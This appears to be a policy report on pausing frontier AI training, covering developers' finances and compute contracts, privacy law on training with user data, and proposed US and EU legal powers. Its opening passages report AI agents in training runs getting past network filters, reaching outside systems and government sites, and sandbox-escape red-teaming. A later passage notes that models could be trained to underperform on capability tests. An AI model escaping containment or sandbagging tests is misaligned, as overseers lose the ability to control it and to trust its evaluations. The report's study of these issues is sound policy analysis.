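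OpenAI could release the first version of GPT-6 Astra without the large run, which was for future versions. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that it did so on 3 September. Existing products stayed on sale in the meantime. Customers had to wait longer for Astra because OpenAI delayed parts of its development and release to strengthen its safeguards. OpenAI also warned them that the new safety checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks.

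The September pause covered more of OpenAI's work. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a filter meant to keep it off the internet and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and later paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) adds that the company expects to have to "hit pause" again as other problems emerge.

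The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI ended that pause on 1 October, after it had set teams of agents to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found. The company had said it would not resume training the model that caused the incident.

The pause seems to have covered OpenAI's own use of its models and not customers' access, since OpenAI said it resumed "internal inference" on 1 October, in a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. A ban on tool use could have seriously affected customers if it had applied to them, because a programming agent has to run code. The 11 days apparently run from the incident itself, so the wider pause was shorter than that.

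Anthropic suspended some cybersecurity tests and higher-risk training after four of its models accessed other organisations' systems from a misconfigured test environment. It wrote in August that the training pause had lasted several weeks. The Indian Express (2026) reports that Anthropic separately delayed the initial training of an advanced model by more than a month to improve its protection against theft. Anthropic still released new versions of Claude to customers in September, and its revenue kept growing.

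These pauses show that a developer can stop much of its training while still serving customers, but they are weak evidence about a freeze lasting years. Each pause lasted days or weeks, some training continued during most of them, and customers had reason to expect better models soon. OpenAI also had a new model almost ready to release. A company that entered a long freeze with several finished models could release them one at a time, and its customers might notice little for months.

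### What Anthropic has agreed to buy

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, a rate of about $68 billion a year. In the first half of the year, Anthropic spent about 19% of its revenue on marketing and the fees of cloud companies that resell Claude. At that rate, they would cost $13 billion a year, leaving $55 billion for compute, salaries and everything else.

Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals by stated amount will cost $103 billion a year once suppliers have delivered the capacity. The estimate spreads each deal evenly over its term, except the one with SpaceXAI, a subsidiary of SpaceX, which it counts at the full monthly rate. This method gives the yearly costs below for each deal.

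| Supplier | Stated amount | Term | Cost per year | Can Anthropic cancel? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | $37 billion | Yes, from early 2027, with 90 days' notice |
| Broadcom | About $161.2 billion | Five-year leases | $32 billion | Only after a default |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16 billion | Only if Google breaches the contract and does not remedy it |
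| Amazon | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11 billion | Only if Amazon breaches the contract and does not remedy it |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | $7 billion | Only after a similar breach, or for capacity not yet delivered |

If revenue stayed at $68 billion, Anthropic would be $48 billion a year short before paying its staff. To cover the five deals, it would need revenue of about $127 billion (103 ÷ 0.81), or 1.9 times the third-quarter rate.

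Cancelling the SpaceXAI deal would cut the yearly bill to about $66 billion and the shortfall to about $11 billion. The other four deals are much harder to leave, and Anthropic owes Google and Amazon a minimum even if it uses less capacity. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* reports that in an earlier, confidential version of the prospectus, Anthropic put its planned spending at $518 billion or more, about 80% of which it either could not cancel or would owe regardless of use.

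The $103 billion leaves out interest on the Broadcom leases. It also leaves out several other contracts, including up to $44.6 billion with Nscale and about $41.3 billion with Lambda, two companies that rent out computing capacity. According to Observer, Anthropic's commitments came to $900.9 billion by 10 November, with some payments due as late as 2045. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) notes a further $150 billion to $175 billion of possible payments under agreements without fixed amounts, which Anthropic had left out of its total a week earlier.

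But the payments build up gradually as capacity arrives. Anthropic has $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027, about $16 billion more than the $55 billion it would have left from sales.

Anthropic had about $250 billion in reserve after its share sales in November, so it could cover a shortfall for some time. The next table shows how long that money would last if the compute deals cost their full yearly amount and salaries and other costs stayed at the first-half rate of about $11 billion a year.

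| Annual revenue | Yearly shortfall with all five deals | How long $250 billion lasts | Yearly shortfall without SpaceXAI | How long $250 billion lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $34 billion (half the present rate) | $87 billion | 2.9 years | $49 billion | 5 years |
| $68 billion (the present rate) | $59 billion | 4.2 years | $22 billion | 11 years |
| $136 billion (twice the present rate) | $4 billion | Decades | None | No limit |

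So Anthropic would probably not run out of money quickly if it stopped training new models, even if it lost half its revenue. Including the smaller deals left out of the calculation would shorten the time its money would last, while slower deliveries and a smaller research staff would lengthen it.

Borrowing might become more expensive just when Anthropic needed it. Anthropic can cover some of the Broadcom lease payments by issuing Broadcom up to $42 billion of notes, which may convert into shares, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, a summary of a Fortune report. The interest rate is normally 9%, but it rises to 13% if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions.

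The shortfall comes from compute ordered for future growth. In the first half of 2026, serving paying customers cost about 15 cents per dollar of revenue. At that rate, serving them would cost $10 billion on revenue of $68 billion. After paying that and $11 billion in other costs, the company would have about $34 billion of the $55 billion left. A company that had planned for a freeze and ordered only the compute its customers needed could therefore be very profitable.

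### Moving research chips to customers

A freeze would also give Anthropic much more capacity to sell. Serving paying customers took at most 27% of its compute in the first half of 2026, so if it moved all the rest to them, it could serve about 3.7 times as much (1 ÷ 0.27). To pay for the five deals, it would need only 1.9 times its present revenue. It could earn that by selling about half of the enlarged capacity at current prices, or all of it at just over half of current prices.

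This calculation assumes that research chips can do customers' work equally well. Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD and manages them as one shared pool, so it can probably move many of them to customers' work. But it could not move all of them, because it would still need some for security tests, its staff's use of Claude, and free users.

It also assumes that customers want that much more of the same models. Anthropic's customers wanted more compute than it could supply, and the company reported net revenue retention of 900%, meaning existing customers as a group were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. But Anthropic has not published how much demand it left unmet, and some customers may have spent more because the models kept improving.

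Customers could reduce Anthropic's revenue quickly. According to Observer, usage-based sales supplied 79% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so most of Anthropic's income falls as soon as customers use Claude less. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) reports that five customers supplied about a quarter of revenue over the same period, and that many customers could leave at any time. Anthropic's largest compute contracts would continue for years after those customers left.

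### If only one company stops

If one company stopped training new models, its rivals would soon overtake it, since a new model has typically stayed at the top of Epoch AI's index for only about seven weeks. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, a frontier model would be 28 points behind the newest ones after two years, which is seven times the difference between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

Customers might leave more slowly than the company's models fall behind on benchmarks. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a report for investors, estimates that a benchmark lead has a half-life of six to 12 months but that the cost of switching suppliers does not fade in the same way. A business that has connected Claude to its own software, trained its staff and approved the security arrangements may not want to repeat that work for a slightly better model. This argument weakens as the difference in quality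 grows. It also doesn't apply to new customers, who have no supplier to switch from and can choose the better model.

Most of Anthropic's business customers also have an obvious alternative in OpenAI. The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimates that Anthropic receives 55% of American business spending on direct software connections to language models, and that the two companies together receive 86%. The exact shares are uncertain because Menlo is an investor in Anthropic and based its estimates partly on a survey of nearly 400 decision-makers. thezvi links Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter to a period when its models compared poorly with rivals'. Going years without a new model would probably hurt its sales much more.

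Rivals' new models would also become cheaper to use. Anthropic says that a task costs about 40% less with Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, than with Opus 5, and that typical workloads cost about 25% less with Fable 5.1 than with Fable 5. It attributes both reductions to lower prices and greater efficiency, and says it preserved its margins. A company that had stopped training would get little of this efficiency, so matching its rivals' prices would reduce its margin.

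Anthropic has a large margin to give up. If p is the new price as a fraction of the old one, serving a request still pays as long as

0.81p > 0.15,

where 0.81 is the share left after partner fees and marketing and 0.15 is the cost of serving a request that used to sell for 1. The price could therefore fall by about 80% before Anthropic lost money on the average request.

Anthropic would become unable to pay for the compute deals much sooner. After one 40% price cut, customers would have to use about three times as much as they do now to bring in the necessary $127 billion a year. After a second 40% cut, they would have to use more than five times as much. That is more than Anthropic could supply with its present chips, although the capacity on order would raise the limit.

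A company's models could stay on sale even after the company failed. If Anthropic went bankrupt, a buyer that took over Claude but not its compute contracts would have a reason to keep running it as long as customers paid more than it cost to serve them. Customers might face higher prices or poorer service for a while.

Developers have shown little interest in a long unilateral freeze. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*, Altman said in August that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime". OpenAI's own pauses lasted weeks. Anthropic told investors that releasing more capable models is essential to attracting customers and increasing revenue, and that delays for safety could weaken its competitive position. According to thezvi, it also claims in its prospectus that it will lose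 to rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI.

### If every company stops

If a freeze applied to every developer, the best existing models would remain the best, and customers would have less reason to leave. The models would still become outdated in some ways. A model trained in 2026 would lack information about a programming language invented in 2028, though the provider could include the manual with each request. Developers could also improve the software around the models, and perhaps the models themselves, depending on which updates the rules allowed.

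During a training freeze, no company would have to match the efficiency of a rival's new model, so one cause of recent price cuts would disappear. Cheaper chips and better serving software would still reduce costs. Anthropic has not published how much of the 40% price cut for Opus 5.5 came from efficiency and how much from its decision to charge less, so we can't use that figure to predict prices during a freeze.

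Price competition would continue and could become fiercer. OpenAI and Anthropic had already cut the prices of their leading models to the same level by November 2026. During a freeze, neither could justify a higher price by releasing a better model. If the rules only capped capability and let weaker developers catch up, the pressure on prices would be greater. Once open-weight models, which were only months behind in 2026, caught up with the best closed ones, any company with enough chips could sell the same quality of service.

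Every developer would also have spare research chips at the same time. A single company could use its spare chips to meet unmet demand, but if all developers did this, total supply could grow faster than demand. If they all divided their compute as Anthropic does, moving the research chips to serving would raise the industry's serving capacity to 3.7 times its present level. If prices had to fall by 73% before customers would use all of that capacity, revenue would stay the same, because 3.7 × 0.27 is about 1. Anthropic would do far more work for the same $68 billion and still be $48 billion short. Its revenue would rise only if customers' use grew by a larger factor than prices fell.

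Long-term contracts would make the price competition worse. Because Anthropic must pay Google and Amazon a minimum amount regardless of use, it would save little by leaving their chips idle and would be better off selling the capacity at almost any price. Other developers with similar contracts would have the same incentive. Prices could then fall below the normal cost of serving customers.

A company that stopped training new models while its rivals continued could try to rent its spare chips to them, although that would help them train models that overtake its own. If every company stopped, few developers would be left to rent the chips. An analyst at the ratings agency KBRA told Fortune that Google's chips would be harder to rent out again than Nvidia's because fewer customers can use them. The contracts that Anthropic can leave most easily are mostly for Nvidia chips, so cancelling them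 would leave it with a larger proportion of chips that are harder to rent out.

Suppliers would have a stronger reason to renegotiate during a general freeze, because they could not easily find another customer for the same capacity. Google and Amazon would have a further reason, since they own shares in Anthropic and would lose money if it failed. But they also develop rival models, and Anthropic warns in its prospectus that their interests may differ from its own. Broadcom has promised to cover part of the lenders' losses, up to about $43 billion, if Anthropic stops paying some of its leases. It might rather accept lower payments for longer than take back chips that nobody else wanted.

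## Can privacy law and contracts keep users' data out of training?

Contracts already keep most business customers' data out of training, and many consumers can keep theirs out by changing a setting. Privacy law adds some limits, but it generally lets developers train on conversations if they tell users and respect objections. Developers can get much of what makes models stronger from other training data, so even perfect compliance with these rules would probably slow progress very little.

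### What the developers' terms allow

In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) examined 28 privacy policies and related documents from six American developers, mostly as they stood in May 2025. All six companies appeared to train on consumers' chats by default. The evidence was weakest for Amazon. Its privacy policy didn't mention AI training, so the researchers relied on a notice in its chatbot. The companies' main privacy policies often left out important details, and OpenAI spread the description of its practices over six documents.

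The table combines the study's findings on Meta with the other companies' own terms.

| Developer | Trains on consumers' chats by default? | How to opt out | How long it keeps chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | A setting that covers new conversations | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days |
| Anthropic | Yes | A setting that covers new and stored chats in future training | Up to five years, or 30 days after an opt-out |
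| Google | Yes, for adults | Turning off "Keep Activity" | 18 months unless the user changes it, or 72 hours after an opt-out |
| Meta | Yes | No clear route | No fixed limit |
| DeepSeek | Yes, after removing identifying details | Turning off "Improve the model for everyone" | No fixed limit |

Google's default comes from Google (2025), which used an older name for the setting.

Deleting a conversation does not always remove it from a developer's systems. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) lets the company keep text that it has already separated from the user's account for training. Under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), deletion does not cover chats that human reviewers have seen, which Google keeps for up to three years. DeepSeek's *Privacy Policy* lets the company keep data for as long as it needs to, including to improve its services. cncsmonster's *Does DeepSeek Train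 on API Data?* quotes terms that limit DeepSeek's use of conversations to "a minimal extent", which leaves the company to decide how much that is.

Opting out has exceptions too. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, if a user who has opted out gives an answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation. Anthropic's consumer terms, quoted by ConductAtlas, contain the same exception. They also let Anthropic train on conversations it flags for safety review, to get better at detecting harmful content. At Google, feedback can include the last 24 hours of a user's chats.

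Until September 2025, Anthropic trained on consumers' chats only with their explicit agreement. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), published on 28 August, gave existing users until 8 October to accept new terms and choose whether to allow training if they wanted to keep using Claude. For people who allowed training, the company extended storage from 30 days to five years. The change covered new chats and coding sessions and any old ones that users resumed. Anthropic described the change as giving users a choice, while King and colleagues classify it as training by default.

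Business customers get much stronger protection. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* forbid it to train on these customers' content. OpenAI does not train on data from its business products or its API, which connects other companies' software to its models, unless the customer opts in. Under the *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*, Google uses the requests and answers of non-paying users to improve its products, but not those of paying customers. King and colleagues call this a two-tier system. Large businesses supply most of Anthropic's revenue, so most of its sales bring in money but no training data.

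These promises last only as long as the contract terms, and Anthropic can change its commercial terms on 30 days' notice, though not retroactively. In June 2026 it began to require 30 days of data storage for anyone using its most capable models. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026), this applied even to most businesses that had agreements to store nothing. The storage was meant to help detect misuse, and the ban on training stayed in place. But the change shows that a developer can make customers accept new data terms if they want its best models.

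### One corrected coding session

Suppose a programmer asks an AI model to write code that calculates when invoices are due. The code fails for 29 February, she corrects it, and her tests pass. The session contains a task, a wrong answer, a right answer and evidence that the right answer works, so it would make a good training example. Her account and settings mostly determine how the model's developer may use the session. The next table applies the terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to this example.

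| Account | Store the session | Have people label it | Train on it | Count the failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal, no opt-out | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Personal, with opt-out | Yes, for a time | For safety work only | No, with an exception for safety at Anthropic | Yes, in anonymous statistics |
| Personal, with opt-out, but she rates the answer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Business or paid API | Usually | Not for training | Only if the business opts in | Depends on the contract |

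Coding tools follow the same pattern. Google's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) for Gemini CLI* states that Google may train on code that people enter through a personal account but not through a paid business account. OpenAI has a separate setting for training on the full working environment of Codex, its programming agent, and changing the ChatGPT setting does not change it.

Counting failures is the hardest use to classify. By default, OpenAI does not use business customers' content "to improve our models", and it lists finding usage patterns and measuring quality among its uses of data that businesses choose to share. Counting failures in business customers' content to plan the next model therefore seems to require their permission. Anthropic's ban mentions only training, but its contract also treats customers' content as confidential and lets the company use it only to exercise its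 rights and meet its obligations. Counting failures to keep the service working fits that clause better than counting them to decide what the next Claude should learn.

When users with personal accounts opt out of training, the developer can still collect anonymous statistics, which may give it much of the value of a coding session. For example, once the developer knows that its model handles leap years badly, its staff can write a thousand similar tasks with automatic tests, without using any of the user's code.

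### How European law treats training

The European Union's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), applies to information about identifiable people. It covers the programmer's session while the developer stores the session with her account, even if the code mentions only invoices. If the developer makes the session truly anonymous, the law no longer applies, so the developer can train on it without asking. The GDPR has no rule against making a model more capable.

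Under the principle of purpose limitation, a company must state why it collects personal data and may not later use it for an incompatible purpose. Developers therefore list model improvement among their purposes from the start. A developer that collected coding sessions only to answer requests would have to show that training was compatible with that purpose, or ask for consent.

The company also needs a legal ground for each use. For training, OpenAI and Google rely on "legitimate interests", which does not require consent. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), a body of national privacy regulators, accepted in Opinion 28/2024 that this ground can cover AI training, depending on the case. The company must have a real and lawful interest, the data must be necessary for it, and the interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh it.

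For the coding session, the developer would find necessity hard to show if it could write equally useful tasks with automatic tests itself. Good substitutes weaken the legal case for using real conversations, but they also mean that a ban would slow progress less. The developer has a better case for using conversations about advice or writing, where substitutes are poorer, but these are also more likely to contain intimate details, which count against the developer in the final balancing.

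Regulators have found these rules hard to enforce. In November 2024 Italy's privacy authority decided to fine OpenAI €15 million, partly for training ChatGPT on users' personal data "without having an adequate legal basis", as quoted in ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. It also alleged an unreported data leak and missing age checks. A Rome court annulled the decision on 18 March 2026. The court considered only the first of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal, according to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order*.

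That ground concerned which authority could hear the case. Under the GDPR, the regulator in the country where a company has its main European office normally leads cross-border cases. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* stresses that the court found Italy had no right to judge OpenAI but did not clear the company of the charges. Whether OpenAI's training was lawful therefore remains undecided. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes the Italian decision as the only final one of its kind, though Italy also fined the maker of Replika, a companion chatbot, €5 million in 2025.

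Meta won a more direct ruling in Germany in May 2025, when the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused a consumer group's request to stop the company from training AI on adults' public posts on Facebook and Instagram. The court found that Meta could rely on legitimate interests, partly because users could object or make their posts private. But this was a preliminary ruling in urgent proceedings, and it concerned only public posts. The objection to training on private conversations with a chatbot would be stronger.

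The European Commission tried to settle the question by law in November 2025 in its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital rules. A new Article 88c would have stated that legitimate interests can cover developing and operating AI. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) describes a companion provision, Article 9(2)(k), for sensitive data, such as health details, that appears incidentally in AI training.

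The EDPB and the EU's own data protection supervisor supported the proposed Article 88c of the GDPR if it came with safeguards, according to Agence Europe (2026), but the member states opposed it in a compromise text of 15 April 2026. Developers can still rely on the existing law, so the headline of Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* is overstated. ZTFR's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* argues that Article 88c would have clarified the law without transforming it. The GDPR changes were still a proposal in June 2026. Lawmakers had separated them from the changes to the EU's AI Act so they could finish either set without the other (Addleshaw Goddard, 2026).

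### Limits on the largest platforms

The EU's Digital Markets Act restricts data use for a different reason, to stop the largest platforms from using their size against competitors. It applies to companies that the European Commission designates as "gatekeepers". The first group, designated in 2023, included Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and ByteDance, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

Under Article 5(2), a gatekeeper needs a user's consent before it combines personal data from one of its main platform services with data from another service. This could matter to companies that train on data from several products. King and colleagues found that Microsoft used data from its Bing search engine, its MSN website and its chatbot. But the Cologne court provisionally held that Meta would not be "combining" data if it put posts from Facebook and Instagram into one training set without linking the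 same person's data across the two. If other courts agree, Article 5(2) will have little effect on training.

Article 6(2) bars a gatekeeper from competing with its business customers by using non-public data that they generate on its platform. Amazon, for example, may not study sellers' private sales figures to decide which products to sell itself. The rule would cover the coding session only if the programmer's employer used a designated platform service and the gatekeeper used the data to compete with that employer. Training a better general model might not count as competing with the employer.

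### Deletion orders in the United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, so its powers depend largely on what a company has told its users.

The FTC has sometimes made companies delete models as well as data. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, which had trained face-recognition software on pictures from users of its photo app. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had misled users about face recognition and kept photos after people closed their accounts. The company had to delete those photos and the models it had built with users' pictures. A year later WW, formerly Weight Watchers, paid $1.5 million and agreed to destroy data that its weight-loss app had collected from children without their parents' permission, along with any algorithms derived from the data.

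King and colleagues counted three companies that had to delete both data and algorithms, none of which was a large language model developer. Such orders punish companies for obtaining data improperly, so they give users little protection from a company that clearly announces its plans and then trains on all the data those plans cover.

In February 2024 the FTC warned AI companies that loosening their data rules through quiet, retroactive changes to their terms could be unfair or deceptive. Anthropic's 2025 change looks fairly safe by this standard, because the company announced it, required users to choose whether to allow training, and excluded old chats unless users resumed them. The FTC would have a much stronger case against a company that promised the programmer it would not train on her session, then changed its terms without telling her and trained on it.

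### How a regulator could check

An outsider cannot tell from a privacy policy what a developer actually trains on. A regulator could open test accounts, opt out, and enter code containing invented function names that appear nowhere else. If a later model completed those names, that would suggest the developer had trained on the opted-out data. If it did not, the developer might still have done so, because models do not memorise most text that appears only once in their training data.

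Inspecting the training data itself would be more reliable. If a fraction q of the examples should not be there, the chance of finding at least one in a random sample of n is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If one example in a thousand breaks the rules, a sample of 3,000 will include at least one violation about 95% of the time, but an inspector also has to recognise it. Developers remove names and account numbers to protect privacy, and this can erase the only evidence of whether a user had opted out. A developer could solve this by attaching to each example a code that records the user's permission without revealing their identity.

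The regulator would also need to see reward models (models that score answers), rewritten conversations and other material made from the originals. Otherwise, a developer could delete the programmer's session but train on an AI-written copy of it. Anthropic says it records every time a reviewer opens a stored conversation from its most capable models, in a log that reviewers cannot alter. With a similar record of the data that enters training, a regulator could trace examples back to their source. It would be much harder to detect a developer using conversations only to count the model's failures, since the count may appear only in a line of an internal report.

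### Removing data from a trained model

Once a model has trained on the programmer's session, deleting the stored copy does not undo the training. Training shifts many weights slightly, and later examples shift the same weights again, so the developer can't simply subtract her contribution. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* states that data stays in finished models and in training runs already under way, even after a user opts out.

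The only sure way to remove the session's influence is to go back to a copy of the model saved before it trained on the session, then redo the training from that point without the session. The developer can keep the pre-trained model and redo only the later stages if it used the session only in post-training, but it may have to repeat most of the work if the session went into pre-training. It would also have to deal with any other models trained on this one's outputs.

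Researchers have developed cheaper methods, known as machine unlearning, that adjust a finished model to remove particular information. But a model might stop reproducing the programmer's code and still handle leap years better because it was trained on that code. That may satisfy her privacy interest without removing the gain in capability.

A regulator can avoid the problem by ordering the developer to delete the whole model, which the EDPB's opinion also allows in some cases. This would be a severe penalty for a model with millions of customers, because the developer would have to go back to selling an older model until it had trained a replacement. Regulators would probably hesitate to order deletion over a small amount of unlawful data.

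### How much progress would remain

If every developer obeyed all these rules, they would still have an enormous number of conversations to train on. Meta already has more conversations from its AI characters than it can use. ChatGPT had 700 million users in August 2025, so 70 million would have remained even if nine in ten had opted out. Those remaining users might not be typical, and models trained on their conversations could suit everyone else less well. European rules also do little to stop a developer from training on Americans' conversations and selling the resulting model in Europe.

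Anthropic's history suggests that a company can reach the frontier with much less user data. Claude 3 Opus took first place in Epoch AI's index after its release in March 2024, when Anthropic still trained on consumers' chats only with their explicit agreement, except in cases such as feedback. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress sped up from October 2025, around the time of the new terms, but it attributes most of the acceleration to AI's help with research. Data collected that autumn also could not have improved models immediately.

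OpenAI says that users' content improves its models' general abilities, and Anthropic told users in 2025 that sharing chats would help future models with coding, analysis and reasoning. Both companies were asking people to share data when they made these claims, and neither said how large the benefit was. Sessions in which a programming agent works for hours on a real project may be more valuable for training than ordinary chats, and personal accounts supply more of these sessions as the agents spread.

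A ban on training with customers' conversations, even when customers consent, would go further than any of these rules. It would probably hurt chat products more than progress in mathematics or programming, and developers could still learn from counts of failures. Banning the use of those counts too would cut off more of the data that developers get from deployment, but it would make faults such as GPT-4o's flattery harder to notice and fix.

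## Can national law limit training, or the money for it, while products stay on sale?

A national law could ban companies from training stronger models while leaving today's products on sale, but the main AI laws in Europe and the United States don't do this. They mostly require developers to assess the risks of their most capable models and publish what they find. Limiting the money for training would be less reliable than limiting training directly, because a company barred from spending sales revenue on training can often spend investors' money instead.

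### Which updates make a model more capable?

A law that freezes training has to define which changes to a product remain legal. Suppose a company serves a model that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and it is considering seven changes. The compute figures below are illustrative.

| Change | New weights? | More capable? | Extra training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security repair to the surrounding software | No | No | None |
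| Lower price | No | No | None |
| New interface that lets the model use a web browser | No | Yes, in practice | None |
| Smaller, cheaper copy | Yes | Usually not | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| Fine-tuning for law firms | Yes | In legal work | 2 × 10²² |
| More computing time per answer | No | Often | None |
| Large new reinforcement learning (RL) run | Yes | Yes | 5 × 10²⁵ |

The new interface, the extra computing time and the RL run could all let customers do much more with the model, but only the RL run involves training. A freeze on training would allow the other two unless the law also limited how companies run finished models.

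A cap on the size of further training runs would also block some harmless changes. A cap of 10²⁵ operations would stop the RL run, but it would also stop the training of the smaller copy, which can do little that the original can't. A cap of 6 × 10²⁵ would allow both. The company could split a large run into several small ones, so the cap would have to apply to the total training a model receives after a fixed date.

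Some security fixes need training too. A company that discovers its model helps people build weapons may have to retrain it to refuse. But exempting all safety training would leave a large gap in the law, because reinforcement learning that makes a model more reliable can also make it more capable.

The law could instead test capability, allowing an update if the new version scores no more than d points above the version on sale when the freeze began. Comparing each version only with the previous one would let small permitted gains add up. Choosing d is hard because a model's score on Epoch AI's index can be uncertain by several points. With a margin of one or two points, random variation in scores would often look like progress. A margin of five points would make this error less likely, but would allow more than four months of progress at the recent pace of 14 points a year. Companies could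 also train a model to do badly on the tests. A workable law would probably combine the two methods, with a small compute allowance for routine repairs and capability tests for anything larger.

### When legal duties begin

The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 are in force. The *FRONTIER Act* is a bill that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. All three use training compute to determine which models they cover.

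| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold (operations) | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| During training | Notify the European Commission | Follow the company's own safety framework, if large | The same, and register each year |
| During internal use | Few duties unless the model is also on the market | Regular risk summaries from large developers | Risk summaries every three months, and outside assessment of the largest developers |
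| At release | Risk assessment and documentation | Public report | Public report |
| Can the government stop training? | No general power | No | Temporarily, if it finds an imminent catastrophic risk |

Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, so the duty can begin before training ends. But the Act applies to models that companies place on the EU market, and it generally exempts models used only for research. If a model on the market proves dangerous, the Commission can make the developer restrict or withdraw it, but this power doesn't stop the developer from training the next one.

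Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model using more than one third of the original's compute takes on a model provider's duties for the result. One third of 2 × 10²⁶ is about 6.7 × 10²⁵, so none of the seven changes would qualify. If the original developer makes the change, the Commission treats the result as the same model, however large the RL run. The rule therefore determines which company is responsible for a model and would not limit progress.

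In California, a company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts a training run above the threshold, but it doesn't need the state's permission to train. Its main public duty begins when it releases a new or substantially modified model. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also write and follow a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office groups Illinois's SB 315 with these two laws.

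Companies write these frameworks themselves, so they have some control over what the law binds them to do. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers both the California and EU rules, applies to models the company has released and only "in some cases" to models it uses internally. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticised Anthropic for writing a separate compliance framework with no binding provisions on internal use. Amodei defended it as necessary for flexibility, according to thezvi.

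### The bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act goes further than these laws because it would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend "development, deployment, or internal use" of a model. An order could apply to any one of the three, so the Secretary could halt an RL run and leave the existing product on sale. The order would also cover versions the developer made by fine-tuning the model or training it further with RL.

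The conditions are strict, however. The Secretary must find an imminent risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with certain weapons, a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and renewal would need a fresh finding. One order of each kind would last 135 days in total, which is enough for an emergency, but the Secretary could not order a freeze simply because AI was progressing too fast.

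The bill's definition of an update is also a problem. A "substantial modification" is a significant change in how a company deploys a model, such as adding a feature or releasing the model's weights, that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. This could include the browser interface, which a compute threshold misses. But a large RL run might not count until the company released the result. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would have 180 days to write detailed criteria.

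The same official could raise the 10²⁶ threshold but not lower it. If better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given capability each year, after two years a developer could match today's 10²⁶ model with 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations. The new model would fall outside the law unless Congress lowered the threshold.

The bill's size tests also have a gap. To count as "large", a developer must both have had more than $50 million of revenue over three years and have spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A company with no product, such as Safe Superintelligence, could spend billions and never qualify, so it would not have to register, publish a framework or report on internal use. Anthropic's June proposal avoids this problem. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), it covers developers of very large models if either their annual AI revenue exceeds $500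 million or their annual spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion.

Anthropic later shared a draft bill based on this framework with members of Congress, and it leaked in October. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to halt a model. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the government could block a model's release or use only if it posed an imminent risk on the same scale as in the FRONTIER Act. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. thezvi thought it was stronger in some ways, but doubted that it was better than no law because it would override so much state law.

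Both proposals would also take powers away from the federal government, which in June 2026 made Anthropic suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. The FRONTIER Act would make its own procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic's draft would bar every federal agency except the Commerce Department from suspending a model's development, release or internal use.

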